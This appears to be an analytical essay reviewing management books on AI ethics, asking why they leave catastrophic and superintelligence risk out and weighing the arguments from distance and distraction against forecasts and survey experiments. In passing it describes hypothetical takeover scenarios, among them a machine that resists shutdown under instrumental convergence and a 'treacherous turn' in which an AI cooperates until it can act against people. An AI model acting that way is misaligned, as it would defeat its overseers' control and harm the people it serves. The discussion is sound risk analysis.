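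The next step is a feasibility analysis, which compares those standards with the company's existing policies, people and committees. Blackman wants the chief executive and the board to back the programme and the chief data officer or chief analytics officer to own it. His cross-functional team includes risk management, compliance, cybersecurity, the general counsel's office and, "in my strong opinion", an ethicist. Employees learn to notice ethical grey areas and refer them to a committee trained to deal with them. According to the book-summary service getAbstract, he also recommends giving all employees financial incentives to take AI ethics seriously. In *Feeling anxious about A.I.?* (Estrada, 2023), a *Fortune* newsletter for finance chiefs, he suggests measuring progress by counting how many of the models a company deployed last quarter led to discriminatory outcomes.

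This design could also cover catastrophic risk. A company that trains large models could adopt a guardrail against releasing any model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon, and it could test for that before every release. The metrics would work less well. A quarterly count of discriminatory models is informative because such failures are frequent, but a count of catastrophes would stay at zero until one happened.

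### How the other guides draw the boundary

Ammanath devotes nine chapters of *Trustworthy AI* to the qualities she wants in an AI system, including fairness, robustness, security and safety. In her summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, she introduces safety by assuring readers that there are "no Terminator types around the corner", then defines a safe AI as one that does not inadvertently cause physical, financial or emotional harm. She gives no reason for the assurance, and her definition does not depend on it.

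Ammanath's definition of safety sets no upper limit on harm, so human extinction would technically count as a safety failure. It leaves out deliberate harm, which she covers mainly under security, where the worry is that criminals might corrupt a system. Neither definition covers a terrorist who gets accurate advice about a pathogen from a chatbot, because the chatbot has not malfunctioned and nobody has corrupted it. Her last quality, responsibility, could still cover this case, because she wants companies to ask whether they should release an AI at all and accepts that "sometimes the answer is no".

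She also argues that no single set of rules can suit every AI. Software that recognises people needs to be far more reliable in a self-driving car than in a stadium, where it only counts visits to the concession stands. This is sensible advice for a tool with a known use, but the maker of a general-purpose model can't list its uses in advance, so it has to ask what the model would let anybody do.

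At least one guide goes beyond harms on the scale of a lawsuit. The publisher's description of *The AI Dilemma* (Powell and Kleiner, 2023) begins by listing wrongful arrests, denial of medical care and "even genocide" as results of the misuse of AI. Genocide is a catastrophe, but this one has already happened and left victims and a history to study, unlike a future loss of control.

Juliette Powell, a technologist and sociologist, and Art Kleiner, a former editor of a management magazine, offer seven principles. The first four say that designers of AI systems should rigorously assess the risk to people, make systems understandable to any observer, let people protect their own data, and confront bias. The other three say that organisations should be accountable for bad consequences, be structured loosely enough to isolate a problem before it spreads, and make it safe for employees to raise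 concerns. The principle about structure is closest to the literature on catastrophic accidents, although it concerns failures that spread within one organisation.

Gambelin's *Responsible AI* (2024) is organised around people, process and technology, the usual headings for organisational change. *Governing the Machine* (2025), by the AI governance specialists Ray Eitel-Porter, Paul Dongha and Miriam Vogel, is meant, according to its subtitle, to help readers navigate the risks of AI and "unlock its true potential". Both books assume a reader who runs an organisation and wants to use AI well. A book for that reader is unlikely to give catastrophe a large role, though it could still discuss it.

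### The argument for leaving catastrophe out

The guides' definition of ethical risk implies an argument that their authors don't set out formally:

1. A company's AI ethics programme should cover the harms that the company can cause, foresee and be blamed for.
2. For most companies, a catastrophe from advanced AI is none of these.

*Conclusion:* catastrophe from advanced AI lies outside most companies' programmes.

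The first premise is reasonable for setting priorities, but the conclusion follows only if the programme should cover nothing else, which is much harder to defend. Blame is an especially odd condition for an ethicist to accept, because if spreading election disinformation is wrong, it is wrong whether or not anyone traces it to the company. The condition comes from the business half of the definition, since a harm that nobody blames on the company does not hurt its business.

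An insurer that automates its claims department can't by itself start a pandemic or lose control of a superintelligence, but it can contribute to harms that many companies cause together. Suppose 5,000 companies use the same model to process payments, and each plans to switch to the same rival supplier if the model fails. Each plan is sound on its own, but if the model fails everywhere at once, the rival can't serve all 5,000 companies. The gradual loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe works in a similar way, since no single decision to hand work over to AI is decisive.

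Blackman discussed the problem of shared causes in a March 2025 episode of his podcast, which dealt with the "1000 hands" that touch an AI before it becomes a product. His guest, Jason Stanley, works on managing risks spread across that supply chain. Most of the people in it, though, still made a product for somebody. Companies that merely use the same product at the same time are harder to fit into any one company's programme, because each can truthfully say that its own restraint would change almost nothing. This is a good reason to want regulation or common purchasing standards, but it doesn't justify leaving the subject out of a book for executives, since they lobby governments and sign purchasing contracts.

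Some business writers discussed catastrophic risk. In a June 2023 article for the business school IMD, Michael Watkins and Ralf Weissbeck told business leaders that they had a responsibility to work with developers to reduce AI's extreme risks to humanity.

The second premise is false for a company that builds the most advanced models. Developers have safeguards to keep their models from helping people make biological weapons, which shows that they foresee such a harm. Blackman's audience includes companies that build models, since his clients have included Amazon, which both builds and buys them.

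A buyer has much less influence, but still some. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, Estrada reported four risks that Blackman considered specific to generative AI. Chatbots make things up, give reasons for their answers without having deliberated, and may manipulate customers when used for sales. The fourth risk is that only a few companies build the models, so those who buy and adapt them share responsibility for the result. For this problem, Blackman recommended a feasibility analysis that includes a benchmark for "sufficiently safe for deployment". None of the four risks is itself catastrophic, but a buyer could apply the same analysis to catastrophic risks by asking the supplier for its test results on dangerous abilities and not buying if there are none.

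The distinction between building and buying AI has also become less clear. Blackman describes an AI agent as a language model that is connected to other tools and can choose how to reach a goal the user sets. A retailer that connects a purchased model to its customer database, email and payment systems has built an agent, even if it has never trained a model.

Blackman excuses a manager who approves an AI system that then goes wrong in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This is fair to the manager, but people can foresee a kind of harm without knowing how it will happen. An airline knows that aircraft crash, though it can't say which part will fail next. After May 2023, an executive could hardly claim that nobody had mentioned the possibility of catastrophe, although there was no agreed estimate of its probability.

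Blackman treats a lack of foresight differently in the case of employees. He says companies "simply cannot predict" all the ways their staff will use generative AI, and concludes that they need to get much better at spotting and avoiding trouble. The same reasoning would support some preparation for catastrophe.

Blackman compares finding who is at fault when an AI agent fails to investigating a helicopter crash. Investigators have to consider the design, manufacture, maintenance, pilot and air traffic control, and they have no general rule for deciding where the fault lies. In June 2026 his podcast guest Fabio Tollon, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, distinguished moral responsibility from moral answerability. On traditional theories, people deserve blame only for what they understand and control, and AI seems to undermine both conditions. Answerability may help when blame is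 hard to assign. Under a programme built on it, a company could be asked to account for its part in a shared harm even if no court would find it at fault.

Blame also has a ceiling, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If $p$ is the probability of a harm, $H$ its cost to everyone and $W$ the value of the company, then:

$$\text{company's expected loss} = p \times \min(H, W)$$

Here $\min(H, W)$ is the smaller of the two. For example, suppose a company worth $1 billion has hiring software with a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, for which the company would have to pay in full. The expected loss is $1 million, both for the company and for everyone. The company is also developing a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm to everyone is $100 million, a hundred times as much as from the hiring software. But the company can lose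 no more than the $1 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10,000, a hundredth as much as from the hiring software. A risk officer who correctly ranks the two by their expected cost to the company will therefore put the hiring software first.

If ethical risk is defined as damage to the company, the definition fails to cover human extinction, which would leave no court, customer or newspaper to impose a loss. This is the definition's most serious problem because it remains even when a company knows it could cause a catastrophe.

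### What managers can do about it

The best defence of the guides is that managers need tasks they can carry out. Blackman was pleased when readers told him they now knew what to do, and his complaint about empty ethics statements also applies to statements about catastrophe. An insurer's announcement that it was committed to preventing human extinction would not change how anyone in its claims department behaved. Blackman warns that staff do the bare minimum when they suspect a programme exists for publicity. He wants them to understand and accept the reasons for it, which is easier when they can see whom a system might hurt.

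Many companies have not managed even the basics. On his podcast in May 2026, Blackman discussed a survey in which the Thomson Reuters Foundation found that 85% of companies gave their employees no training on AI risks. A company like that is unlikely to do anything useful about superintelligence, but learning which AI systems it runs and who can stop them would at least leave it better prepared for an emergency of any size. This defence doesn't depend on the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

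The need for specific, practical advice justifies leaving out the unsolved parts of the control problem, but not tasks that a manager could start right away. Asking suppliers how they test for dangerous abilities, limiting what an agent may do without approval, and keeping staff who can run a critical process by hand are all as specific as promising not to sell customer data.

Emily Gorcenski makes a broader criticism in *Book Report*, her January 2023 review. Gorcenski is a technology consultant who trained as an aeronautical engineer and later worked in medical device research. She credits Blackman's book with a usable structure and with taking on the "fluffy nothingness" of corporate ethics statements. But she thinks Blackman avoids the larger questions, treating ethical problems one at a time and never asking how ethics might shape the technology as a whole. In medicine, the Nuremberg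 Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report give people a basis for judging research and dealing with abuses. She wants AI ethics to have comparable force, so that it sometimes stops a company from making money. In her view, Blackman seems unwilling to say that ethical behaviour might mean giving up millions or billions of dollars.

Gorcenski criticises profit and the lack of penalties for developers who ignore ethical norms, not the absence of superintelligence. But defining ethical risk as risk to the company excludes both subjects. A programme that starts with one company's exposure to risk leaves no room to ask what the industry should refuse to build, whether the objection is injustice or extinction.

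Gorcenski's criticism is slightly too harsh on one point. In *Publications*, Blackman lists two *Harvard Business Review* articles that call for an AI ethics committee and for an institutional review board, the kind of body that approves or rejects medical research on people. A board with that power could cost a company a lot of money. But the company could still overrule the board or replace its members, so Gorcenski's point about outside penalties stands.

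Blackman is familiar with the wider debate. In May 2025 he devoted a podcast episode to whether people should ignore claims about AI's existential threat. His guests, Risto Uuk and Torben Swoboda, examined three popular reasons for ignoring them and found each one flawed. Another guest, the philosopher Marcus Arvan, argued that nobody can align or control AI reliably. Blackman aired these arguments on a show for curious listeners, but his advice to companies focuses on other risks.

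### Worst cases chosen company by company

In his second book on AI, *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge*, published in April 2026, Blackman abandoned much of the method of his first, *Ethical Machines*. He told People Managing People that the standard approach, which he had defended in the first book, was "just broken", and he suggested using two of its chapters as kindling. The publisher's description compares the standard approach to a guidebook for cat owners, which is no help to someone who has just acquired a tiger.

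One reason was that a large company usually needs one or two years to pass an AI policy. The fastest Blackman had seen took nine months. In his May 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article, "What Are Your Company's AI Nightmares?", he described a Fortune 500 company that spent nearly a year on a policy. According to Gallagher (2026), a business ethics speaker who discussed the article in *AI Ethics Programs Are Failing*, the board approved the policy in May 2024, and a new kind of AI from OpenAI had overtaken it within six months.

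The other reason was that agents differ too much for one checklist. Blackman estimates that out of 20 required procedures, ten might suit a particular agent and ten might be irrelevant, while another ten that it needs would not be on the list. He now asks companies what their ethical nightmares with AI are, what resources they have to avoid them, and how they will train people to use those resources.

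| | *Ethical Machines* (2022) | *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Values, turned into things the company will always or never do | The worst outcomes people can name |
| Who does the work | A senior data executive, with a cross-functional team and a committee | Teams of five to eight, formed wherever the company needs one |
| Time | Nine months to two years to pass a policy | Pilots of six to ten weeks |
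| Technology in mind | Systems with a narrow task, such as scoring applicants | Generative AI and agents |

Policies and risk boards stay, but a team turns to the board only when it meets something it can't handle. Blackman was already talking about ethical nightmares when he promoted *Ethical Machines*, and he had told companies to deal with them in the first phase of a programme, but he now puts the nightmares before the values. When he asked executives what fair AI looks like, they gave many contradictory answers, but they could readily describe a disaster. He also noticed, rather late by his own account, that engineers routinely start with what could go wrong. Aircraft designers, for example, look for the ways a plane can break and then try to prevent them.

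This brings him closer to the safety researchers in method, and partly in subject. *Ethical Machines* dealt with systems that may perform a set task unfairly. The newer book has a chapter on agents, which Blackman calls autonomous about means because the user supplies the goal and the system decides how to reach it. Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence also concerns the means a machine might choose. Blackman worries about failures that cascade from one connected tool to another and about agents that go "off the rails" faster than people can follow. He wants teams to keep monitoring systems after deployment. When a company buys an AI product, he suggests including the supplier on the team, which would let the buyer ask about the underlying model.

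The nightmares remain on the scale of a single company. In Blackman's example for a personnel department, a company discovers that its AI has systematically refused interviews to women over 40. Gallagher lists widespread discrimination, invented facts in a report to a client, and customers tricked into buying things they don't want. Any of these could seriously harm a company, and the people discussing them can do something about all of them. But neither a personnel team nor a marketing team has a reason to name an engineered pandemic. Blackman suggests asking the three questions about a single AI product, a department or the whole organisation. Under that scheme, no team is responsible for asking what would happen if thousands of organisations made the same reasonable choice.

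By the deletion test, catastrophic risk is still not core to his advice. The three questions, the teams and the pilots would stay the same if any passage about extinction were removed. But a company that builds advanced models could apply the method to catastrophic risks without changing any of its steps. Each team uses a worksheet to score nightmares by likelihood and severity of impact, and then ranks them. A catastrophe ranks lower if the team measures impact as damage to the company, because the company's losses are capped, but even a very unlikely one could rank first if the team counts the harm to everyone.

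## Two reasons for setting superintelligence aside: distance and distraction

AI ethics guides could leave catastrophe out simply by defining ethical risk as risk to the company. Several strategy books and introductions to AI gave reasons for leaving it out, mostly versions of two arguments. The first is that superintelligence is decades away or impossible, so managers need not plan for it. The second is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing or from projects that would pay off now. The two arguments are independent, because discussing a near danger could waste a board's time if the board could do nothing about it, and a danger fifty years away might still deserve an hour of discussion each year.

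### The argument from distance

Business authors rarely spell out the argument from distance, but it needs something like three premises:

1. Superintelligence will not arrive within the period a manager plans for, or it will never arrive.
2. Managers need to plan only for what may happen within that period.
3. If superintelligence does get closer, people will see it coming and have time to prepare.

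*Conclusion:* managers can leave superintelligence out of their plans.

Authors usually leave out the third premise, but the argument fails without it, because some preparations may take longer than the warning allows. The premise resembles an objection that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* calls the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, that humanity will pass several points where it could still stop a dangerous machine. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk himself, though mainly from malicious use. The paper answers the checkpoints argument by pointing out that developers have often failed to predict what their models could do, and that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023. People might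 therefore miss the danger, or see it and fail to agree on stopping.

The first reason, distance, combines two claims, that superintelligence won't come soon and that nobody can build it. Business authors often add that companies don't need anything so advanced to profit from AI. These claims require different evidence, and some have held up better than others.

### Not soon: *Prediction Machines* and *AI Superpowers*

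In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat the end of the world mostly as a joke about timing. Kotlikoff (2019), in *Does Prediction Machines Predict Our AI Future?*, lists their answers to five questions about AI. There will still be jobs, inequality may grow, a few large companies may or may not control everything, and some countries will give up privacy to gain a competitive advantage. On whether the world will end, they answer that the reader still has time to read the book, which commits them to very little. Kotlikoff, an economist at Boston University, describes their attitude to AI's economic effects as a mixture of "We don't know" and "What me worry?", but guesses that they were privately as scared as anyone. Gans had studied the problem himself. His paper *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) models an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

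The book's more serious reason for calm is its distinction between prediction and judgement. It holds that the current generation of AI supplies prediction and little else, so people still have to decide what they want. The blogger Bayesian Investor expected this distinction to work well in the near term but asked which parts of judgement would remain hard to automate in the long run. An AI might predict what a person would say after careful thought. Developers have since done something similar by training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The distinction described the products on sale in 2018 rather than a limit on machines. Bayesian Investor also thought that the book gave no clear reason for dismissing the possibility that people might become as unemployable as horses, and that it was probably considering only the next five or ten years.

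In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee gives reasons for thinking AGI is distant. According to AI and Faith's review, also titled *AI Superpowers*, which quotes him at length, he saw no known algorithms for AGI and no clear engineering route to it. He thought it was "many decades, if not centuries" away and might never come. In a 2020 interview, Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*, he said AGI would need a series of breakthroughs, each at least as large as deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that drove AI's progress in the 2010s. Machines would have to learn across many domains and independently of any domain, understand natural language, reason with common sense, plan, and learn from a few examples. He said he could not guarantee that scientists would fail.

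Lee repeated the point while promoting *AI 2041*, a later book of essays and short stories. In Next Big Idea Club's *AI 2041*, he objects that theories of the singularity rely on faster computers and leave out the need for new ideas. The objection is fair against anyone who infers superintelligence from computing power alone. But Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion already included recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, so he and Lee disagree about how large that difficulty is.

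Lee sets superintelligence aside but warns of a different disaster. He estimated that within 15 years AI would be technically able to replace 40 to 50% of American jobs. For comparison, American unemployment peaked at 24.9% in 1933. Strategic Finance's *A New AI Social Contract* quotes him describing the "real underlying threat" as "tremendous social disorder and political collapse" caused by unemployment and inequality. Political collapse would harm a whole society, so Lee is still predicting a catastrophe, but one that doesn't involve AI escaping human control.

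Lee's main proposal is that governments pay a "social investment stipend", a decent salary for people who do care work, community service or education. Without the threat of mass unemployment, the stipend would lose most of its justification. By the deletion test, catastrophic risk is therefore core to *AI Superpowers*, while superintelligence is speculative. A reader who learned only that AGI was centuries away would have missed the book's most alarming forecast.

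### Not possible: *Inside AI*, and a CEO guide that takes no side

Akli Adjaoute, who built fraud-detection software before writing *Inside AI* (2024), calls his ninth chapter *Technological singularity is absurd*, but his list of topics more cautiously includes the "unlikelihood" of the singularity. Companies buy insurance against unlikely events, so if Adjaoute shows only that the singularity is improbable, managers still need to know how improbable it is and how bad it would be.

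As he describes it, the fear is that an AI "gains its own will" and takes control of the planet. Bostrom's argument doesn't need a will in that sense, because his sand-counter would resist a shutdown whether or not anyone thinks it wants anything. Showing that machines have no will of their own would therefore not refute instrumental convergence.

Adjaoute also writes about the human brain and the lack of intelligence in machines. Discussing *AI 2041*, Lee makes the related point that nobody knows how to teach machines abstraction or common sense, because nobody knows how the brain learns them. But a machine can acquire an ability before engineers understand that ability in people. Language models learned the rules of English conversation from examples, without anyone writing the rules down for them, and researchers are still working out how the models store them.

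In the introduction to his short book *What Every CEO Should Know About AI* (2022), the management scholar Viktor Dörfler calls himself an enthusiast, but neither a "carnival barker" nor a "harbinger of doom" who predicts that AI will enslave or exterminate humankind. He associates such predictions with a certain type of person without explaining why anyone makes them, so the risk serves only to help describe his own position.

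Dörfler's own account of uncertainty would have given him a better way to discuss superintelligence. Following the economist Frank Knight, he separates risk, where the probability of every outcome is known, from uncertainty, where decision-makers lack some of that knowledge. They may be able to find out what is missing, or it may be unknowable, for instance because it depends on what competitors choose to do. Superintelligence belongs under uncertainty, since nobody has a reliable probability for it and much depends on the choices of rival laboratories. But an event isn't improbable just because its probability is unknown. Dörfler tells chief executives to use their intuition about unknowable matters, and he never suggests ignoring them.

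### How the claims look in late 2026

Within about seven years of Lee's interview, machines had acquired most of the abilities he listed as missing, though common sense is harder to assess. Language models now work across many subjects, converse in ordinary language and pick up a new task from a few examples. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires planning. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*.

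One of the breakthroughs he was waiting for, the transformer, had already happened. Google researchers introduced this network design, which underlies today's language models, in 2017, the year before *AI Superpowers* appeared. The third premise requires managers to recognise the next breakthrough in time, but they can't count on doing so if someone who had spent decades in AI could underestimate one that was already in print.

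There is some evidence for Good's intelligence explosion, but less than the amount of code AI now writes would suggest. AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes there still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that the laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. If AI is adding effort while the rate of improvement stays steady, then what Bostrom calls recalcitrance must be rising too. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, so even the people closest to the evidence describe it differently.

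Published forecasts for AGI differ by decades. *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (Walsh, 2025) collected several. Musk had predicted AGI by 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic in 2026 or 2027, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia in 2029. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, expected it to take several more decades. Musk, Amodei and Huang all run companies that benefit when investors expect AGI soon, which is a reason to treat their dates with caution, though they could still be right.

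The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published a more systematic set of answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) said 2047. This milestone is harder than AGI, which doesn't require outperforming such strong professionals in every field. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before the run of mathematical results that began that summer.

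These dates are compatible with the claim that superintelligence is far off. The year 2050 is 32 years after *AI Superpowers* and just about fits "many decades". The "centuries" in the same sentence has much less support, as does the idea that machines will never reach superintelligence. Managers also can't treat a central estimate of 2050 as a guarantee that nothing will happen before then. Even 2050 matters to pension funds and electricity companies, which routinely make commitments that last until then.

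Better forecasts won't fix the second premise, because how unlikely an event must be before a planner can ignore it depends on how bad it would be. The philosopher Huw Price put this principle in the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), meaning that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it needs to be for us to take it seriously. A 2% chance of superintelligence within a ten-year plan would be too small to affect a pricing decision, but very large for a danger that might kill everyone.

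People still use the argument from distance in public debate. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in reply to a call for an international treaty, has the subtitle "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." But many countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, even though nobody has shown that it has ever produced a child. A ban may be easier to agree on before anyone has a product to protect.

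### Not needed: weak AI is enough

The economic case for setting superintelligence aside has lasted better. Iansiti and Lakhani make it in the opening chapter of *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020), a Harvard Business School strategy book. They describe a portrait that looks like a lost Rembrandt, which an advertising agency and Microsoft produced for the Dutch bank ING in 2016 using algorithms trained on 168,263 scans of the painter's work. They use "strong AI" for machines that simulate human reasoning and "weak AI" for machines that perform tasks people used to do, and conclude that "imperfect, weak AI is already enough to transform the nature of firms".

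They explain this through scale, which a company can achieve without a machine that has general intelligence. When software sets a price, recommends a product or approves a loan, the company can serve more customers without adding staff and management at the same rate. It can also connect the process to other services and learn from the data. In their example, smartphone makers and social networks, rather than Fuji or digital camera makers, destroyed Kodak's film business without even considering Kodak a competitor.

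Most companies had hardly begun to use weak AI. Dörfler cites a 2017 survey of 3,000 executives, managers and analysts by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the Boston Consulting Group. Almost 85% believed AI would let their companies gain or keep a competitive advantage, but only about one company in five had built it into any product or process, and one in 20 had done so extensively. A chapter on superintelligence would have been of little practical use to managers at these companies.

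However, the claim is about benefits and doesn't show that stronger AI will remain distant or that weak AI is safe. Iansiti and Lakhani warn that companies without the old limits on growth pose new threats, and list privacy, cybersecurity, bias and fake news. Traditional companies faced a limited set of problems because their effect on the world was limited. By the same reasoning, weak AI could contribute to much larger harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) considers how existing systems and their near successors might affect the sources of existential risk that researchers already recognise, without assuming that anyone builds AGI.

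*Human + Machine* (2018), by Paul Daugherty and James Wilson of Accenture, also presents superintelligence as beside the point. Its conclusion, *Creating Your Future in the Human + Machine Era*, opens with the common fears that machines will take people's jobs and that computers will one day take over the world. Daugherty and Wilson trace both fears to the assumption that humans and machines are competitors. UXmatters' *Book Review* (2019) explains that they want companies to fill what they call the "missing middle", the work that people and machines do best together. They drew on a sample of 1,500 companies and studied 450 organisations more closely.

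This is a reasonable answer to the fear about jobs, but it doesn't address the fear of a takeover. A machine planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would work well with people until it was powerful enough to act against them. The book's advice on responsible AI, which includes guardrails and human checkpoints, might help with such a machine in its early stages. But the book recommends these measures because of trust, law, ethics and the social effects of changing how people work, so its advice would be the same if it never mentioned a takeover.

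Daugherty and Wilson revised the book in 2024, the year after the statement on extinction. The conclusion, which had opened with the fear of a takeover, now opens with their estimate that generative AI will add more than $10 trillion in value by 2038, and with the 40% of American working hours that language models could affect. In its description of the book, the publisher warns of a commercial danger, that businesses that neglect AI "will fall behind".

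Dörfler gives chief executives a similar warning. He argues that a company can't opt out of AI because its competitors will adopt it and its customers may expect it. That is probably true of most industries. So writers who reassure managers about superintelligence also urge them to adopt AI quickly. This kind of pressure worries people who study structural risks, because a company that fears falling behind has less patience for testing.

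| Book | Main claim | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *Prediction Machines* (2018) | Not soon | Current AI only predicts, and people supply judgement |
| *AI Superpowers* (2018) | Not soon, perhaps never | AGI needs several breakthroughs as large as deep learning |
| *Human + Machine* (2018, revised 2024) | Not needed | Companies gain most when people and machines work together |
| *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020) | Not needed | Weak AI already removes limits on a company's growth |
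| *What Every CEO Should Know About AI* (2022) | None, only a disclaimer | The author is no "harbinger of doom" |
| *Inside AI* (2024) | Not possible, or at least unlikely | Machines lack intelligence |

### Distraction from harms and distraction from projects

The argument from distraction is that people and organisations have limited attention, so they should talk about extinction less if it draws attention away from something more important. This argument doesn't need a forecast. Critics who use it have very different ideas of what is more important.

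Eric Siegel's *The AI Hype Cycle Is Distracting Companies*, a chapter in a *Harvard Business Review* collection on generative AI, is the clearest use of the distraction argument in a book for managers. Siegel, a machine-learning consultant and former Columbia University professor, complains that stories about an emerging, all-powerful AI were hurting ordinary, practical machine-learning projects even before ChatGPT. Most of these projects, he argues, make an existing operation somewhat more efficient. Calling them "AI" inflates expectations and draws attention away from exactly how they will improve the business.

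Siegel has a good point about sales talk, since a manager who expects a machine that can do anything will probably buy the wrong software. But stories about all-powerful AI can be promises or warnings, and the inflated expectations come mostly from the promises. A board could stop believing its suppliers' promises and still take Bostrom's warning seriously.

Public critics of the 2023 extinction statement were more concerned about people AI already harms. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They also list wage theft through software that manages workers, and workers laid off and then rehired at lower pay to correct a machine's output. They accuse AI companies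 of using frightening but hypothetical scenarios to misdirect regulators.

An executive could cite either Siegel or Hanna and Bender for the view that talk of extinction is a distraction, but Siegel wants more machine-learning projects to succeed, while Hanna and Bender want regulators to restrain some of the same kinds of software. A manager could quote Hanna and Bender to dismiss talk of extinction and then do something they object to, which is cutting staff and rehiring them at lower pay to fix the machine's mistakes.

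Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a more moderate case. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that extinction from AI was less urgent than other dangers. A reckless or malicious person using AI could probably do whatever a rogue AI might eventually do, and much earlier. They also thought the industry's proposed rules would strengthen the companies that proposed them. They argued that if the signatories believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres at once.

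Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted anyone to build such systems. That question goes further than the business books, whose authors generally assume that AI will keep advancing and that a company's task is to keep up.

The worry about distraction is older than ChatGPT. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from pressing problems. One pointed out that Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books contain wonderful stories, which make their scenarios easy to discuss but don't make them the greatest risk. People inside the industry have also used the argument. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk around the 2023 AI Safety Summit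 in Britain, and Nick Clegg of Meta did the same the following year. Mustafa Suleyman considered the debate about superintelligence a distraction even though he wrote *The Coming Wave* about catastrophic risks. Since some technology leaders wanted less talk of extinction, the suspicion that such talk serves their companies can't be entirely right.

### Does talk of extinction really distract anyone?

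*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the distraction argument into parts. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI, which together distract from present harm. The paper checks whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

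The evidence for the causes is weak. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives already had influence because of their wealth and position, and in other industries, such as tobacco, executives had used theirs to play down risks. Politicians kept working on present harms. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, though he signed a narrower law on advanced models in 2025.

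The paper concludes that the distraction argument lacks empirical support, but accepts that some distraction is possible. One of its authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute. However, its evidence about laws and investment is public, so readers can check it.

Experiments offer a more direct test. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online surveys in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The February survey had 3,000 Americans, the May survey had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June survey had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender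 and political ideology.

Participants were assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about extinction risks from AI, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated harms in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

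If the distraction argument is right, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on average ratings. The p-values are corrected for the large number of hypotheses, and smaller values are stronger evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Survey and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
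| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

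Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about existential harm but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. In the first survey, the headlines also raised concern about AI's capability to cause immediate harm. In the third survey, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read about extinction.

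Only one result favours the distraction argument. In the second survey, the extinction headlines lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of the usual threshold for significance after correction. The third survey was larger and found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.146, which gives a rough 95% range for the true effect:

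$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.146 \approx -0.18 \text{ to } 0.40$$

The fall in the second survey is well outside this range. The surveys differed slightly, because participants in the second rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all. But the larger survey showed no sign of distraction.

### From survey participants to boards

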